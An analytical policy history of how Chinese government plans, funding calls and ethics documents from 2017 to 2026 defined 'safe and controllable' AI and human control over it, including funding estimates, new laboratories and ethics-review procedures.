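| 应用上安全可控 | Secure and controllable in application | The overall strategy for research, products and industry |
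| 确保把人工智能发展规制在安全可控范围内 | Ensure that regulation keeps AI's development within a secure and controllable range | The section on supervision |

In the 2017 plan, the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" follows a list of possible harms. AI might change employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with effects on government, economic security and social stability. These are all effects on society, and the list does not include a machine escaping its operator's control. The plan also applies the phrase to the development of AI. When Xi used it in April 2025, Xinhua's summary left out "development" and applied the phrase to AI itself. This fits a shift of attention from the growth of the industry towards the behaviour of its products.

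The phrase "secure and controllable" comes from earlier rules on bank computers. The 2017 plan calls for China to lead in theory, hold the high ground in technology, and keep applications secure and controllable. Chips and operating systems would fall under technology, so the phrase probably concerns how people use AI here. The plan does not explain it, however, and a reader who remembered the banking rules could still have taken it as a preference for domestic suppliers.

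The section on supervision gives the most detail. In DigiChina's translation, AI's development falls within the sphere of the "secure and controllable". This omits the verb 规制 ("to regulate"), so it loses the sense that control is something the state does. The section begins with AI's effects on national security and state secrets, and calls for a system to monitor risks and give early warning. Officials were to concentrate on AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

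It makes sense for a section on security to prioritize jobs, because *anquan* extends to social order, and officials who worry about unrest have good reason to worry about unemployment. When a reporter asked about the risks of AI and mentioned the argument over a self-driving Baidu car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road, Li replied that AI's effects on the economy and society were "controllable" (可控的) overall, and that in the long run technology created far more jobs than it destroyed. Li was making a prediction, whereas under the plan the state has to ensure controllability.

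The supervision section also proposes a two-layer system of regulation, which the English translation garbles. The Chinese text gives equal weight to holding developers accountable for design (设计问责) and having regulators supervise use (应用监督). Together the two layers were to cover algorithm design, product development and application. The plan called for heavier penalties for abusing data, invading privacy and breaching ethics, and for tests of a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability (how far people can understand its decisions) and economic impact.

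These tests come closest to control over systems, and a few other passages also touch on it. Researchers were to study AI with a "human in the loop", and developers were to prepare for emergencies in complex settings. China was to work with other countries on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), a term the plan does not explain. In Marxist writing, alienation is the process by which things people make come to dominate them as an outside power, so the drafters may have meant robots that come to act against human interests.

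If so, they probably did not consider it urgent. Li told reporters that experts generally did not expect "strong AI", close to human intelligence, until around 2050. By "new-generation AI" he meant systems that learn from large amounts of data, and some brain-inspired methods. Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. Given those forecasts, it made sense to treat employment as a more pressing concern than the loss of human command.

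### When "autonomous" means self-steering

English readers can easily misread "autonomous control" in the translation as control over supply. The translation describes it as one of AI's new characteristics and lists it as a technology for drones. The Chinese terms are 自主操控 and 自主控制, and both mean that a machine steers itself. The plan does not use the set phrase 自主可控 ("autonomously controllable").

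The confusion comes from 自主 (*zizhu*), which means "acting on one's own" and can describe a machine or a country. "Autonomous learning" (自主学习) is learning by a machine, while the plan's "indigenous" self-driving platform (我国自主的自动驾驶平台) is one that belongs to China. Even Li mixed the terms at the briefing, when he distinguished simple remote-controlled drones from truly intelligent ones, which he called 自主可控. He evidently meant that the intelligent drones could fly themselves, but officials normally apply that phrase to secure supply chains. Context usually shows which meaning a Chinese speaker intends, but searching for the phrase alone will produce mistakes.

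### What the plan left open

Creemers thought the plan lacked a single goal that anyone could check, like the American Moon landing, but he did not dismiss it, because officials had spent real political capital on the text and would spend considerable resources carrying it out. Triolo and Webster called its attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". That is fair for 2017, because the drafters were already considering accountability for algorithms, though they left nearly all the practical questions to others.

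The plan left open who would control AI. It gave a Party and government group on science reform the task of promoting AI law, and made the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose main job was to advance research, responsible for daily implementation. The supervision section names no regulator, and the plan does not mention the Cyberspace Administration.

The plan also left legal responsibility unsettled. It called for the law to clarify AI's "legal subject" (法律主体) and the rights and duties that follow. The Chinese term could refer to the people and companies that answer for an AI system, or it could leave room for treating the system itself as a legal person. DigiChina's translation, "main body of AI," obscures this distinction, which would determine whom a passenger injured in a self-driving car could sue.

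The 2017 plan set a 2020 target for applying AI widely in key fields, but did not require China to be able to assess and control AI's security until 2025. It does not explain this gap of up to five years. Some delay was unavoidable, since regulators cannot test products that do not yet exist. The plan called for early rules on self-driving vehicles and service robots, but for other uses, companies and local governments could go ahead with little more than a general instruction to be careful.

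The plan also called for annual and mid-term evaluations, but only the output targets, such as 400 billion yuan, had numbers. Nobody had specified what "controllable" AI would look like or how to measure it. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows that the industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020 added measurable goals for AI products.

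## Funding and new laboratories under the plan, 2018 to 2022

Companies in China were investing in AI long before the state set goals for it. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, February 2018) said that Chinese technology giants had already invested "great time and treasure", while the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". The 2017 plan had no budget of its own, so each ministry had to turn it into targets, grants or institutions.

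### Product targets for 2020

The industry ministry, MIIT, acted first. In December 2017 it issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020 that set numerical targets for products, according to DigiChina's translation.

| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Detect over 95 per cent of common diseases, with under 1 per cent false negatives and under 5 per cent false positives |
| Face recognition in busy scenes | Detect over 97 per cent of faces and identify over 90 per cent correctly |
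| Chinese speech recognition | 96 per cent accuracy on average, and 92 per cent from five metres away |
| Translation between Chinese and English | Over 85 per cent accuracy |
| Smart televisions | Over 90 per cent of the market |
| Chips for training AI | 128 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision |
| Digital workshops | Operating costs and development time each down 20 per cent |

Some of these targets are hard to check, though the chip target is much clearer. A system that finds 95 per cent of cases misses 5 per cent, so it can't also keep false negatives under 1 per cent unless the ministry measured the two in different ways. The ministry set accuracy targets for speech and translation without specifying a test set, and accuracy depends heavily on the recordings or sentences that testers choose.

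The ministry set no numerical targets for safety. By 2020 China was to have the framework of a system for AI *anquan* (safety and security), with a platform for testing products, sharing information on threats and responding to emergencies. The closest thing to a measurable rule on control required drones to be able to stay out of restricted airspace automatically, which put that control with the state rather than the pilot.

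The action plan brought little new money. It relied on existing industrial funds and national research programmes, urged local governments to invest more, and proposed subsidies for insuring major equipment that used AI.

### The megaproject's calls

The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the AI megaproject, the one new programme in the plan's "1+N" structure, through calls for proposals. The first, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Each project would last three to five years and could involve up to ten institutions.

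Applicants went through two rounds, first submitting an outline of about 3,000 characters, which had to cover every target in the task, and then a full proposal (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021). Universities and government institutes led all but two of the winning projects in the first call, according to *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research institute.

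The later calls came with the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2020 guide, the ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) and its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022).

| Call | Tasks | Of which basic theory | Central budget (million yuan) | Money that applicants had to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 7 | 870 | Nothing for theory; as much again for shared technologies; twice as much for sensors and chips |
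| 2020 | 22 | 5 | 560 | Nothing for theory; as much again for chips; twice as much for the rest |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 | 534 | Nothing for theory; four times as much for two farming tasks; twice as much for the rest |
| 2022 | 16 | 2 | 472 | Nothing for theory, most work on AI for science, or law; twice as much for the rest |

The four calls total 2.4 billion yuan, or about $350 million. The budget shrank each time, and the share of tasks on basic theory fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The comparison is less exact for 2022, when the call added a task on using AI for major scientific problems. Still, the calls clearly moved away from basic theory, which went against the 2017 plan's principle of putting long-term research ahead of quick returns. Co-funding rules reinforced this shift, because a university can rarely raise twice its grant from other sources without a company that expects to sell the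 result.

Later funding calls also put more emphasis on Chinese technology. The first call included common standards for AI processors but did not specify whose chips should meet them. By 2021, one task was to develop "autonomously controllable" computing units built on Chinese chips, operating systems and programming frameworks. Another was to develop a training chip that used no more than 300 watts and could perform 800 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, over six times the industry ministry's target for 2020. Several tasks required support for PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, the AI programming frameworks of Baidu and Huawei.

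Control over supply was an even more explicit goal of the national programme on cloud computing and big data, one of the existing programmes that make up the "N" in "1+N". The programme aimed to make core technologies autonomously controllable. Its call for 2018, *“云计算和大数据”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2017), offered 625 million yuan, nearly three-quarters of the megaproject's budget.

The 2022 call, dated 12 August, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, included a task on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Teams had to show that they could train models with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on a cluster of 1,000 machines with Chinese chips. The ministry planned up to eight one-year projects and would renew the best. Winners had to release their methods under a permissive open-source licence and take a common test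 on a platform the ministry chose.

The public can now see less of these calls. The 2022 guide is marked as viewable only by registered users of the national science system, although Peking University's medical campus posted a copy. Access to the guide for the successor programme was still restricted in June 2026, when NYU Shanghai told researchers to log in or write to the university for the full version (*2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”*, 2026).

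### What the state paid for controllable AI

The first call, in 2018, included a task (1.6) on machine learning with a "human in the loop", so that people's judgement would prevent bad decisions and "loss of control" (失控) caused by the limits of AI. Officials were therefore funding research on the problem years before leaders spoke about it at length. But the task's stated aim was for people and machines to solve complex problems together, and its concern was more with brittle software than with software that has aims of its own.

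The ministry also added safety to the task on new kinds of neural network. The draft it circulated for comment, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, mentions explainability but not adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model. The final version covers both.

One task in each call had safe or controllable AI as a main purpose.

| Call | Task | What the teams had to deliver | Equal share of the budget |
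|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hybrid intelligence with a human in the loop | Learning methods that combine human and machine judgement | 54 million yuan |
| 2020 | AI safety theory and verification platform | Mathematical checks on at least three common types of model; a platform for simulating attacks and defences | 25 million yuan |
| 2021 | Machine learning with data security and privacy protection | Ways to train on private data; defences against adversarial inputs and poisoned training data | 25 million yuan |
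| 2022 | Legislation for trustworthy AI | At least 20 legal proposals, standards and reports | 30 million yuan |

The last column is a rough estimate because the ministry did not publish the sum for each project. Colvin and colleagues divided the 2018 budget equally among the tasks, and the table does the same for all four calls. On that assumption, the four tasks received about 135 million yuan, or 5.5 per cent of the total. Six more tasks combined explainability, robustness (reliable performance under disturbance) or safety with other aims. Two were on neural networks, and there was one each on advanced machine learning, causal reasoning, foundation models and cars that a driver and a computer steer together. Adding them brings the share to about 13 per cent, which overstates it because most of the foundation model task was about making models bigger and cheaper to run.

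The 2020 safety platform was the most concrete of these projects. Researchers had to develop formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system will behave as specified, for models with at least a million parameters, and less strict tests for models with about 100 million. A million parameters was an ambitious goal for formal verification, but the foundation models in the 2022 call would be 100,000 times larger. Even if the project succeeded, the state would not have been able to formally verify the models it funded next.

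The foundation model task did require trustworthiness to rise by 20 per cent when developers added structured knowledge to a model. But the guide doesn't define a scale for measuring it, so the teams could presumably choose one that suited them.

Only the 2022 legal task lists controllability by name, alongside transparency, fairness and accountability, as a quality of algorithms that lawyers were to study. The task required no co-funding, which made sense because no company could sell the results.

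The same calls funded AI that would help the state monitor society. In 2020, the science ministry asked for a system that could gather information from 100,000 public sources in over 20 languages and warn of social risks. The team had to produce at least 100 algorithms for sensing risk and making decisions, and apply the system in at least two fields. This project probably received about as much central government funding as the safety platform.

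The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds mostly basic research, separately supported work on explainability. Its *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* invited scientists to work on explainable AI, drawing on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with applications such as cleaner use of coal and oil. A larger programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI followed. Its guide for 2022, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, lists the faults of deep learning as poor explainability, weak resistance to adversarial inputs, a heavy need for data and computing power, and a weak theoretical basis. The programme sought to address these by combining learning with explicit rules to open the "black box".

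The guide justifies this research by China's need to lead in international technological competition, and does not present it as a way to keep AI under control. The grants were small, with exploratory projects in the 2024 round eligible for up to 800,000 yuan over three years and larger projects for about 3 million yuan over four years.

### How much public money went into AI research

The megaproject was only a small part of total funding, which nobody outside the government knows. The most careful estimate is in Acharya and Arnold's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), a CSET paper. They started from the finance ministry's 2018 accounts, which divide research spending into basic research, applied research and experimental development but don't list AI.

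One study estimated AI's share of China's research and development spending from programmes that describe their projects. For basic research, it used the Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the foundation's grant money, while the foundation's own figures gave 1.2 per cent for AI alone and 3.2 per cent with automation. The study settled on 1 to 3 per cent. For applied research and development, it examined 594 projects in 40 calls from the National Key R&D Programme. A strict reading counted 22 as AI, and a generous one, which included robots and "smart" systems, counted 85. Adjusting for the size of each programme and rounding gave 3 to 10 per cent. The study then applied these shares to the national accounts.

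| Type of research, 2018 | All public spending (billion yuan) | Estimated AI spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, civilian | 64.9 | 0.65 to 2 |
| Applied and development, civilian | 371.8 | 11 to 37 |
| Military | Not published | 1.8 to 19 |
| Total | | 13.5 to 57.5 ($2.0 to $8.4 billion) |

Basic research made up about 5 per cent of the civilian AI estimate, compared with 15 per cent of all civilian research in the accounts. The lower share for AI fits the direction of the megaproject's calls, but the comparison uses two different samples, and Acharya and Arnold warn that their figures should be read only as rough orders of magnitude.

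The estimate in the military row is the least reliable. It starts with 309 billion yuan of science spending that the finance ministry did not itemise and treats all of it as military, which Acharya and Arnold considered highly unlikely. The low figure relies on the same assumption, so the true amount could be lower.

In July 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, said that China's spending on AI systems would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that this was public money or that it was for research, and she published no method, but commentators compared her figure with American research budgets. The $70 billion is over eight times CSET's highest estimate of China's public spending on AI research in 2018, and Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

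Colvin and colleagues counted more strictly, including a project only if AI was its main subject under the American government's definition. They found $138 million that they could compare with American spending: $82 million from the megaproject, $32 million from the Natural Science Foundation and $24 million from the key R&D programmes. They called this total a lower bound, although the megaproject figure is a budget for several years and so overstates spending in a single year.

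Most of the difference comes from what counts as AI. Colvin and colleagues found 61 key R&D projects with AI-related keywords but judged that only 11 were mainly about AI. Those 11 accounted for 0.7 per cent of the funding they examined. If that share replaced CSET's 3 per cent, the low estimate for applied work would drop from 11 billion yuan to under 3 billion. Colvin and colleagues declined to extrapolate this way. The two programmes with good data account for about a tenth of civilian research spending, and analysts had picked them because they were known to fund AI.

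MIT Technology Review went further than CSET, concluding from its estimate that most of China's AI money seemed to go to civilian research, while the United States planned to spend most of its own on defence. Later evidence weakened this contrast. According to the South China Morning Post, CSET researchers reviewed more than 18,300 published Chinese military contracts and concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. The two studies measure different things, because contracts cover purchases as well as research, but contracts are better evidence of military spending than an unexplained remainder in the accounts.

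### Guidance funds

Many of the largest figures in the press came from announcements of investment funds. Government guidance funds often attract private investors by giving up part of the state's profit if a company succeeds. The first was probably set up in 2002 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and their number grew rapidly from 2015. By the end of 2018 there were over a thousand, with combined targets of more than $1.7 trillion, though most supported local industry and infrastructure.

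Acharya and Arnold identified 48 large funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds had raised at most a third of their targets, so these funds had at most $209 billion. If they moved fast, they might invest a fifth of that in a year, or about $40 billion. Only part of that would go to AI, perhaps $2 billion to $8 billion in 2018, and Acharya and Arnold suspected that the true figure was lower. Colvin and colleagues reached a similar upper limit from the total venture capital for Chinese AI companies that year, about $6 billion.

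In 2018 Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, which American commentators compared with the US government's research budget. Colvin and colleagues objected that the sum was not annual, was not for research, did not come from the central government and had been planned but not spent. They found no central guidance fund that invested mainly in AI.

### Companies and cities

The state also gave companies official status, which cost it almost nothing. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to run national "open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime, which makes image recognition software, joined in 2018. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more, among them Huawei for basic software and hardware, the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies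 Megvii and Yitu.

The companies had to share tools and data with smaller firms, and in return they gained official standing in their field. The government chose companies that already led their markets, which supports Triolo and Goodrich's view that the state was catching up with business. By October 2019 the United States had placed six of the 15 companies on its export blacklist, in most cases over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell them technology. These restrictions may help to explain why the 2021 call put so much weight on Chinese frameworks and chips.

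Cities also competed to become national AI pilot zones. Beijing was the first, in February 2019. In August the science ministry issued guidelines, which CSET translated, on how other cities could apply. The ministry aimed to create about 20 zones by 2023, and cities mostly paid for the experiments themselves.

Guangzhou became a pilot zone in 2020, and its city government offered up to 5 million yuan a project under *广州市重点领域研发计划2020年度“人工智能应用场景示范”重大科技专项申报指南*. An AI company had to apply with an organisation that would use its product, and a company that led a project had to put in at least as much as the city. The first topic was drones that inspect power lines. Guangdong province ran a separate programme for up to 15 projects under *2020～2021年度广东省重点领域研发计划“新一代人工智能”重大专项申报指南*, with a stronger emphasis on technological self-reliance. A company in Guangzhou could therefore seek AI grants from three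 levels of government, which is another reason national totals are hard to compile.

The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (April 2018) called for new key laboratories, engineering centres and "frontier science centres", and encouraged universities to take part in military-civil integration. By 2020, universities were to set up 100 degree courses combining AI with another subject and 50 AI schools or research institutes. These targets were much easier to meet than the industry ministry's, since a university can create an institute by renaming a department.

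### The new laboratories

Local governments also built laboratories outside the traditional universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Four became especially important for AI.

| Laboratory | City and year | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | Hangzhou, 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen, 2018 | Guangdong province and Shenzhen |
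| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing, 2018 | Beijing city and the science ministry |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Shanghai, 2020 | Shanghai city |

The Peng Cheng Laboratory's work came closest to the goal of control over supply. Its director, Gao Wen, lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018. The laboratory built a large computing cluster with Huawei's processors, and in 2021 it helped Huawei train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, without American AI chips.

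One such laboratory, the Beijing academy known as BAAI, opened in November 2018 as a non-profit body. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped found it, along with companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Megvii. The city provided the core funding and, under its rules for "new research institutions", gave the academy more freedom over hiring and spending than a university department has. Zhang Hongjiang, a former senior researcher at Microsoft and former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, chaired the council that oversaw the academy. The academy's director, Huang Tiejun, was a professor at Peking University.

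At first BAAI was mainly a funder. It paid scholars who kept their university posts to work on subjects such as the mathematics of AI, machine learning, language processing and the links between brains and computers. Its research agenda resembled the megaproject's, but BAAI could choose people first instead of writing a task and waiting for applications.

In 2020 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence shifted its emphasis to building large models, after OpenAI's GPT-3 showed what larger models could do. A team of about a hundred researchers under Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua, produced Wu Dao, whose second version, in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters. That count makes the model look more powerful than it was, because it used only some of its parameters on any given input. The academy began this work more than a year before the science ministry's call on foundation models.

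BAAI also published principles for the ethical development of AI in 2019, but its reputation came from Wu Dao. The laboratories increased the state's influence over who built large models in China and with what equipment. They contributed much less to understanding how people would control such models, and in 2021 hardly any public laboratory elsewhere had contributed much either.

### AI in the 14th Five-Year Plan

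The legislature approved the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, in March 2021. The plan listed AI first among seven frontier fields of science and technology, ahead of quantum information, integrated circuits and brain science. Its priorities for AI were breakthroughs in basic theory, specialised chips, open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, and progress in areas like reasoning, decision-making, images, speech and language. AI was also one of the fields in which the state would set up national laboratories, the highest rank in the Chinese research system.

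This brought together work the ministries had been doing piecemeal. Chips and frameworks, which the 2017 plan had largely left to older programmes, now counted as core AI research. The emphasis on theory is harder to see in the funding, since only five of the 37 tasks in the megaproject's next two calls were on theory.

AI appeared again among the key industries of the digital economy, with different priorities: industry datasets, smart medical equipment, vehicles and recognition systems. It was thus both a research field and a commercial product, and different ministries were responsible for each.

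The plan uses the phrase "autonomously controllable" in its chapter on manufacturing, to refer to supply chains. It covers the risks of AI itself more briefly. It includes promises to explore rules for self-driving vehicles, online medicine and financial technology, and to improve ethics reviews. It mentions innovation in AI *anquan* technology in one clause of the passage on cybersecurity.

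## Ethics documents define human control, 2018 to 2022

The 14th Five-Year Plan included little on AI ethics beyond a promise of better reviews. By then, officials, scientists and companies had been writing AI ethics documents for about three years, and in these documents "controllable" gradually came to refer to a person's ability to control a machine.

### The Politburo session of October 2018

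The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, who also advised the government on carrying out the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. According to the Xinhua account translated by DigiChina, Xi spoke mostly about growth and technology. He wanted China to hold core AI technologies firmly in its own hands, meaning control over their supply, but Xinhua did not use the word "controllable" for this.

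The word "controllable" came near the end, in a passage on public services. Xi called for AI in schools, hospitals, city management and public security. He then told officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI was safe, reliable and controllable. Xinhua applied the phrase to AI itself, so this change from the 2017 plan's wording had happened by 2018.

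Xi asked for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles to deal with them. He did not name a particular risk or propose a test of control.

### Eight principles, 2019

In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee of specialists in AI and public policy, which published eight governance principles on 17 June. Experts expected the principles to guide scientists and lawmakers, according to Zhang's China Daily report, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019). The table condenses DigiChina's translation of the principles.

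| Principle | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | Serve human well-being and prohibit malicious uses |
| Fairness and justice | Remove bias from data, algorithms and products |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Help weaker regions and people adapt; avoid data monopolies |
| Respect for privacy | Let people know about, choose and revoke uses of their data |
| Safe and controllable | Make systems easier to inspect and harder to disturb |
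| Shared responsibility | Settle who answers for what, and warn people of risks |
| Open collaboration | Work with other countries towards common norms |
| Agile governance | Deal with risks as they arise; study those of more advanced AI |

The fifth principle begins with four qualities that AI systems should "continuously improve": transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability. Controllability is also the principle's title, so the committee's definition is partly circular.

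The next clause lists what systems should "gradually achieve". Auditability means that an outsider can check a system, and supervisability means that someone can watch over it while it runs. Traceability means that an investigator can follow a result back to the data and decisions behind it. Trustworthiness, the last item, is more a judgment about a system than a property of it. The principle ends with robustness, resistance to tampering, and the capacity to assess and manage AI security. The 2017 plan had scheduled that capacity for 2025.

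Nearly all of these requirements concern inspection. A regulator could audit and trace a system that met every one of them, but its user might still have no way to switch it off. The right to choose appears only under privacy and concerns personal data. Because the committee asked for gradual improvement and set no deadline, a company could claim to be complying if its opaque model was slightly less opaque than last year's.

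Other bodies wrote similar texts. A timeline by MERICS (2021), a German think tank on China, includes four principles from Baidu, a white paper on AI security from the standards committee TC260 and a report on ethical risks from another standards group.

### The right to refuse, leave and stop

The science ministry's committee returned to the subject on 25 September 2021 with a longer set of ethical norms. One of its six basic requirements is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), and this time the committee spelled out what people should be able to do:

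- make their own decisions, with full power to do so;
- accept or refuse a service that AI provides;
- leave an interaction with AI at any time;
- halt the operation of an AI system at any time.

The clause ends by requiring that AI always remain under human control. Its two main translations differ. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives people the right to "terminate" a system, while AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, uses "suspend", which is closer to the Chinese verb, 中止. AGORA's version also describes human control as "meaningful", a term from debates about autonomous weapons, but the Chinese has no such adjective. The first right in the clause uses *zizhu* (自主, "autonomous") to describe people, while other texts use the word for self-steering drones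 and self-reliant supply chains.

Later articles turn the rights into instructions for companies. Under Article 16, a company should tell users that a product contains AI, explain its functions and limits, and give them a simple way to leave the "AI mode". Under Article 17, it should monitor its systems, prepare for emergencies, plan compensation for losses and be ready to help others intervene. A bank with an automated adviser, for example, would have to add a notice and an exit button. It would not necessarily have to offer a human adviser to customers who leave, since the norms call for alternatives only for vulnerable groups, and only "as necessary".

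The norms are less clear about who may halt a system. The committee gave this right to "humans" in general, which works for a passenger in a driverless car but not for a patient who dislikes the software that schedules a hospital's operations. It works worst where the state runs the system, because a person filmed by a police camera in the street has no AI mode to leave. The norms apply to officials, and under Article 7 those who manage AI should respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, but the article provides no procedure for the person on camera. Three months earlier, MERICS had warned European policymakers to treat the government's rhetoric on AI ethics "with great caution", because China used and exported AI for surveillance.

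The norms are clearer on responsibility. The 2017 plan had left room for treating an AI system as a legal person, but the committee now insisted that humans bear ultimate responsibility. This is an ethical norm, however, so it would not decide a lawsuit.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the government's first specification on AI ethics, and that it had previously issued only "high-level principles". CSET's translators noted that the committee had provided no means of enforcement and no punishments. The committee took responsibility for explaining the norms and guiding their use, and allowed companies, universities and government departments to write more detailed rules. The OECD's policy database lists the norms as non-binding. Users first gained a binding right to switch off one of these systems in March 2022, when the internet regulator's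 rules on recommendation algorithms took effect.

### From principles to engineering

In July 2021, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and a research arm of the online retailer JD wrote a white paper that tried to connect principles such as "harmony" with things engineers can measure, such as how often a program fails. The preface, in CSET's translation, *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), quotes Xi's 2018 sentence on controllable AI and calls turning abstract principles into technologies and products an urgent task for industry.

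In a white paper, CAICT and JD identified stability, explainability and fairness as the central concerns, all of which engineers can test. For example, they can test stability by blurring or altering a program's input images and measuring how far its accuracy falls, and fairness by comparing error rates between groups of people. The white paper also recommended privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its owners, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individual records.

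MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) found the Chinese approach close to Western work on trustworthy AI, most of which aims to make systems do what people intend. The comparison is reasonable, but a developer can make a program stable, explainable and fair, and therefore predictable, without building in any means of stopping it. CAICT and JD had treated controllability as quality control. They looked further ahead in their advice to the government, which included more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

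Progress was slow. In March 2023 Wang Yuntao of CAICT presented slides with the heading "'Empty talk' of Trustworthy AI is not enough", which UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, published. Wang said that it was hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems, and that some scholars accused companies of shelving their AI principles and using ethics as "moral whitewashing". Some face-recognition apps photographed users' whole bodies without telling them.

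### What scientists found missing

Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, pointed to a technical obstacle to human control, which is that algorithms fail outside the conditions of their training. The right to halt a system helps only if someone notices the failure in time. A driver may see that a car has misread the road, but a doctor is less likely to notice that diagnostic software was never trained on images from a particular type of scanner, because its answers look the same as usual. The Natural Science Foundation's programme on explainable AI aimed to address this weakness in the algorithms themselves.

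Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, was more concerned with institutions. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, reviewed problems that had already appeared, including loss of public trust, insecure data and algorithms, and uncertainty over who was liable for harm. They wanted regulators to expand regulation in stages as the technology advanced, and to combine ethics with law and policy. They also asked for "relatively ample" room for public speech, so that everyone with a stake could join the discussion of AI safety. This was a bold request in a country where the internet regulator polices online debate, and none of the official ethics documents adopted it in those terms.

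### Review committees

The government modelled its enforcement of ethics rules on medicine. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies. The next year a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for offences that included forging ethics approvals, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. The case made ethics review a national issue, and the government extended such review well beyond biology.

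In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on ethics in science and technology. Organisations whose work in the life sciences, medicine or AI touched on ethically sensitive areas had to set up review committees, and ethics was to cover the whole research process. The science ministry had called its 2021 draft "guiding opinions". CSET's translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, describes the shorter title as a step down in authority, but the two general offices that issued the final version outrank the ministry.

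The science ministry and nine other bodies turned the opinions into a procedure with measures that took effect in December 2023. According to AGORA's text of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), the project leader assesses the ethical risks and, if the project falls within the rules, applies to an ethics committee with a research plan, an emergency plan and a declaration of interests. The committee has at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the organisation. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It checks approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and may suspend or end them.

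This gave a committee, rather than the user, the power to stop AI work. But the measures mention controllability only once, in a list of principles for algorithms that also includes fairness and transparency, and do not define it. The committee depends on the organisation it belongs to for staff, offices and money, although the rules require the organisation to let it work independently. For the riskiest projects, a second panel of at least five experts from outside the committee reviews the decision.

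### The AI rules of 2026

In April 2026, MIIT and nine other departments issued AI measures that finally gave committees specific questions to ask. The table compares those questions with the earlier texts.

| Subject | 2019 principles | 2021 norms | Question for reviewers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human command | Nothing specific | People may refuse, leave or halt a system | Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation? |
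| Robustness | Improve it | Improve resistance to interference | Can the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and disturbances? |
| Transparency | Improve it | Tell users about AI, its functions and its limits | Does the developer reasonably disclose purpose, operating logic and risks? |
| Traceability | Achieve it gradually | Achieve it gradually | Do logs record enough about data, algorithms and models at each stage? |

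Traceability changed the most for developers. It was an aspiration before 2026, and now a team without adequate logs can fail a review. The standard for human command became narrower. The committee gave rights to humans in 2021, but in 2026 the ministries ask only about users. The user of diagnostic software is the hospital, so a system could pass this part of the review even if patients had no way to refuse it.

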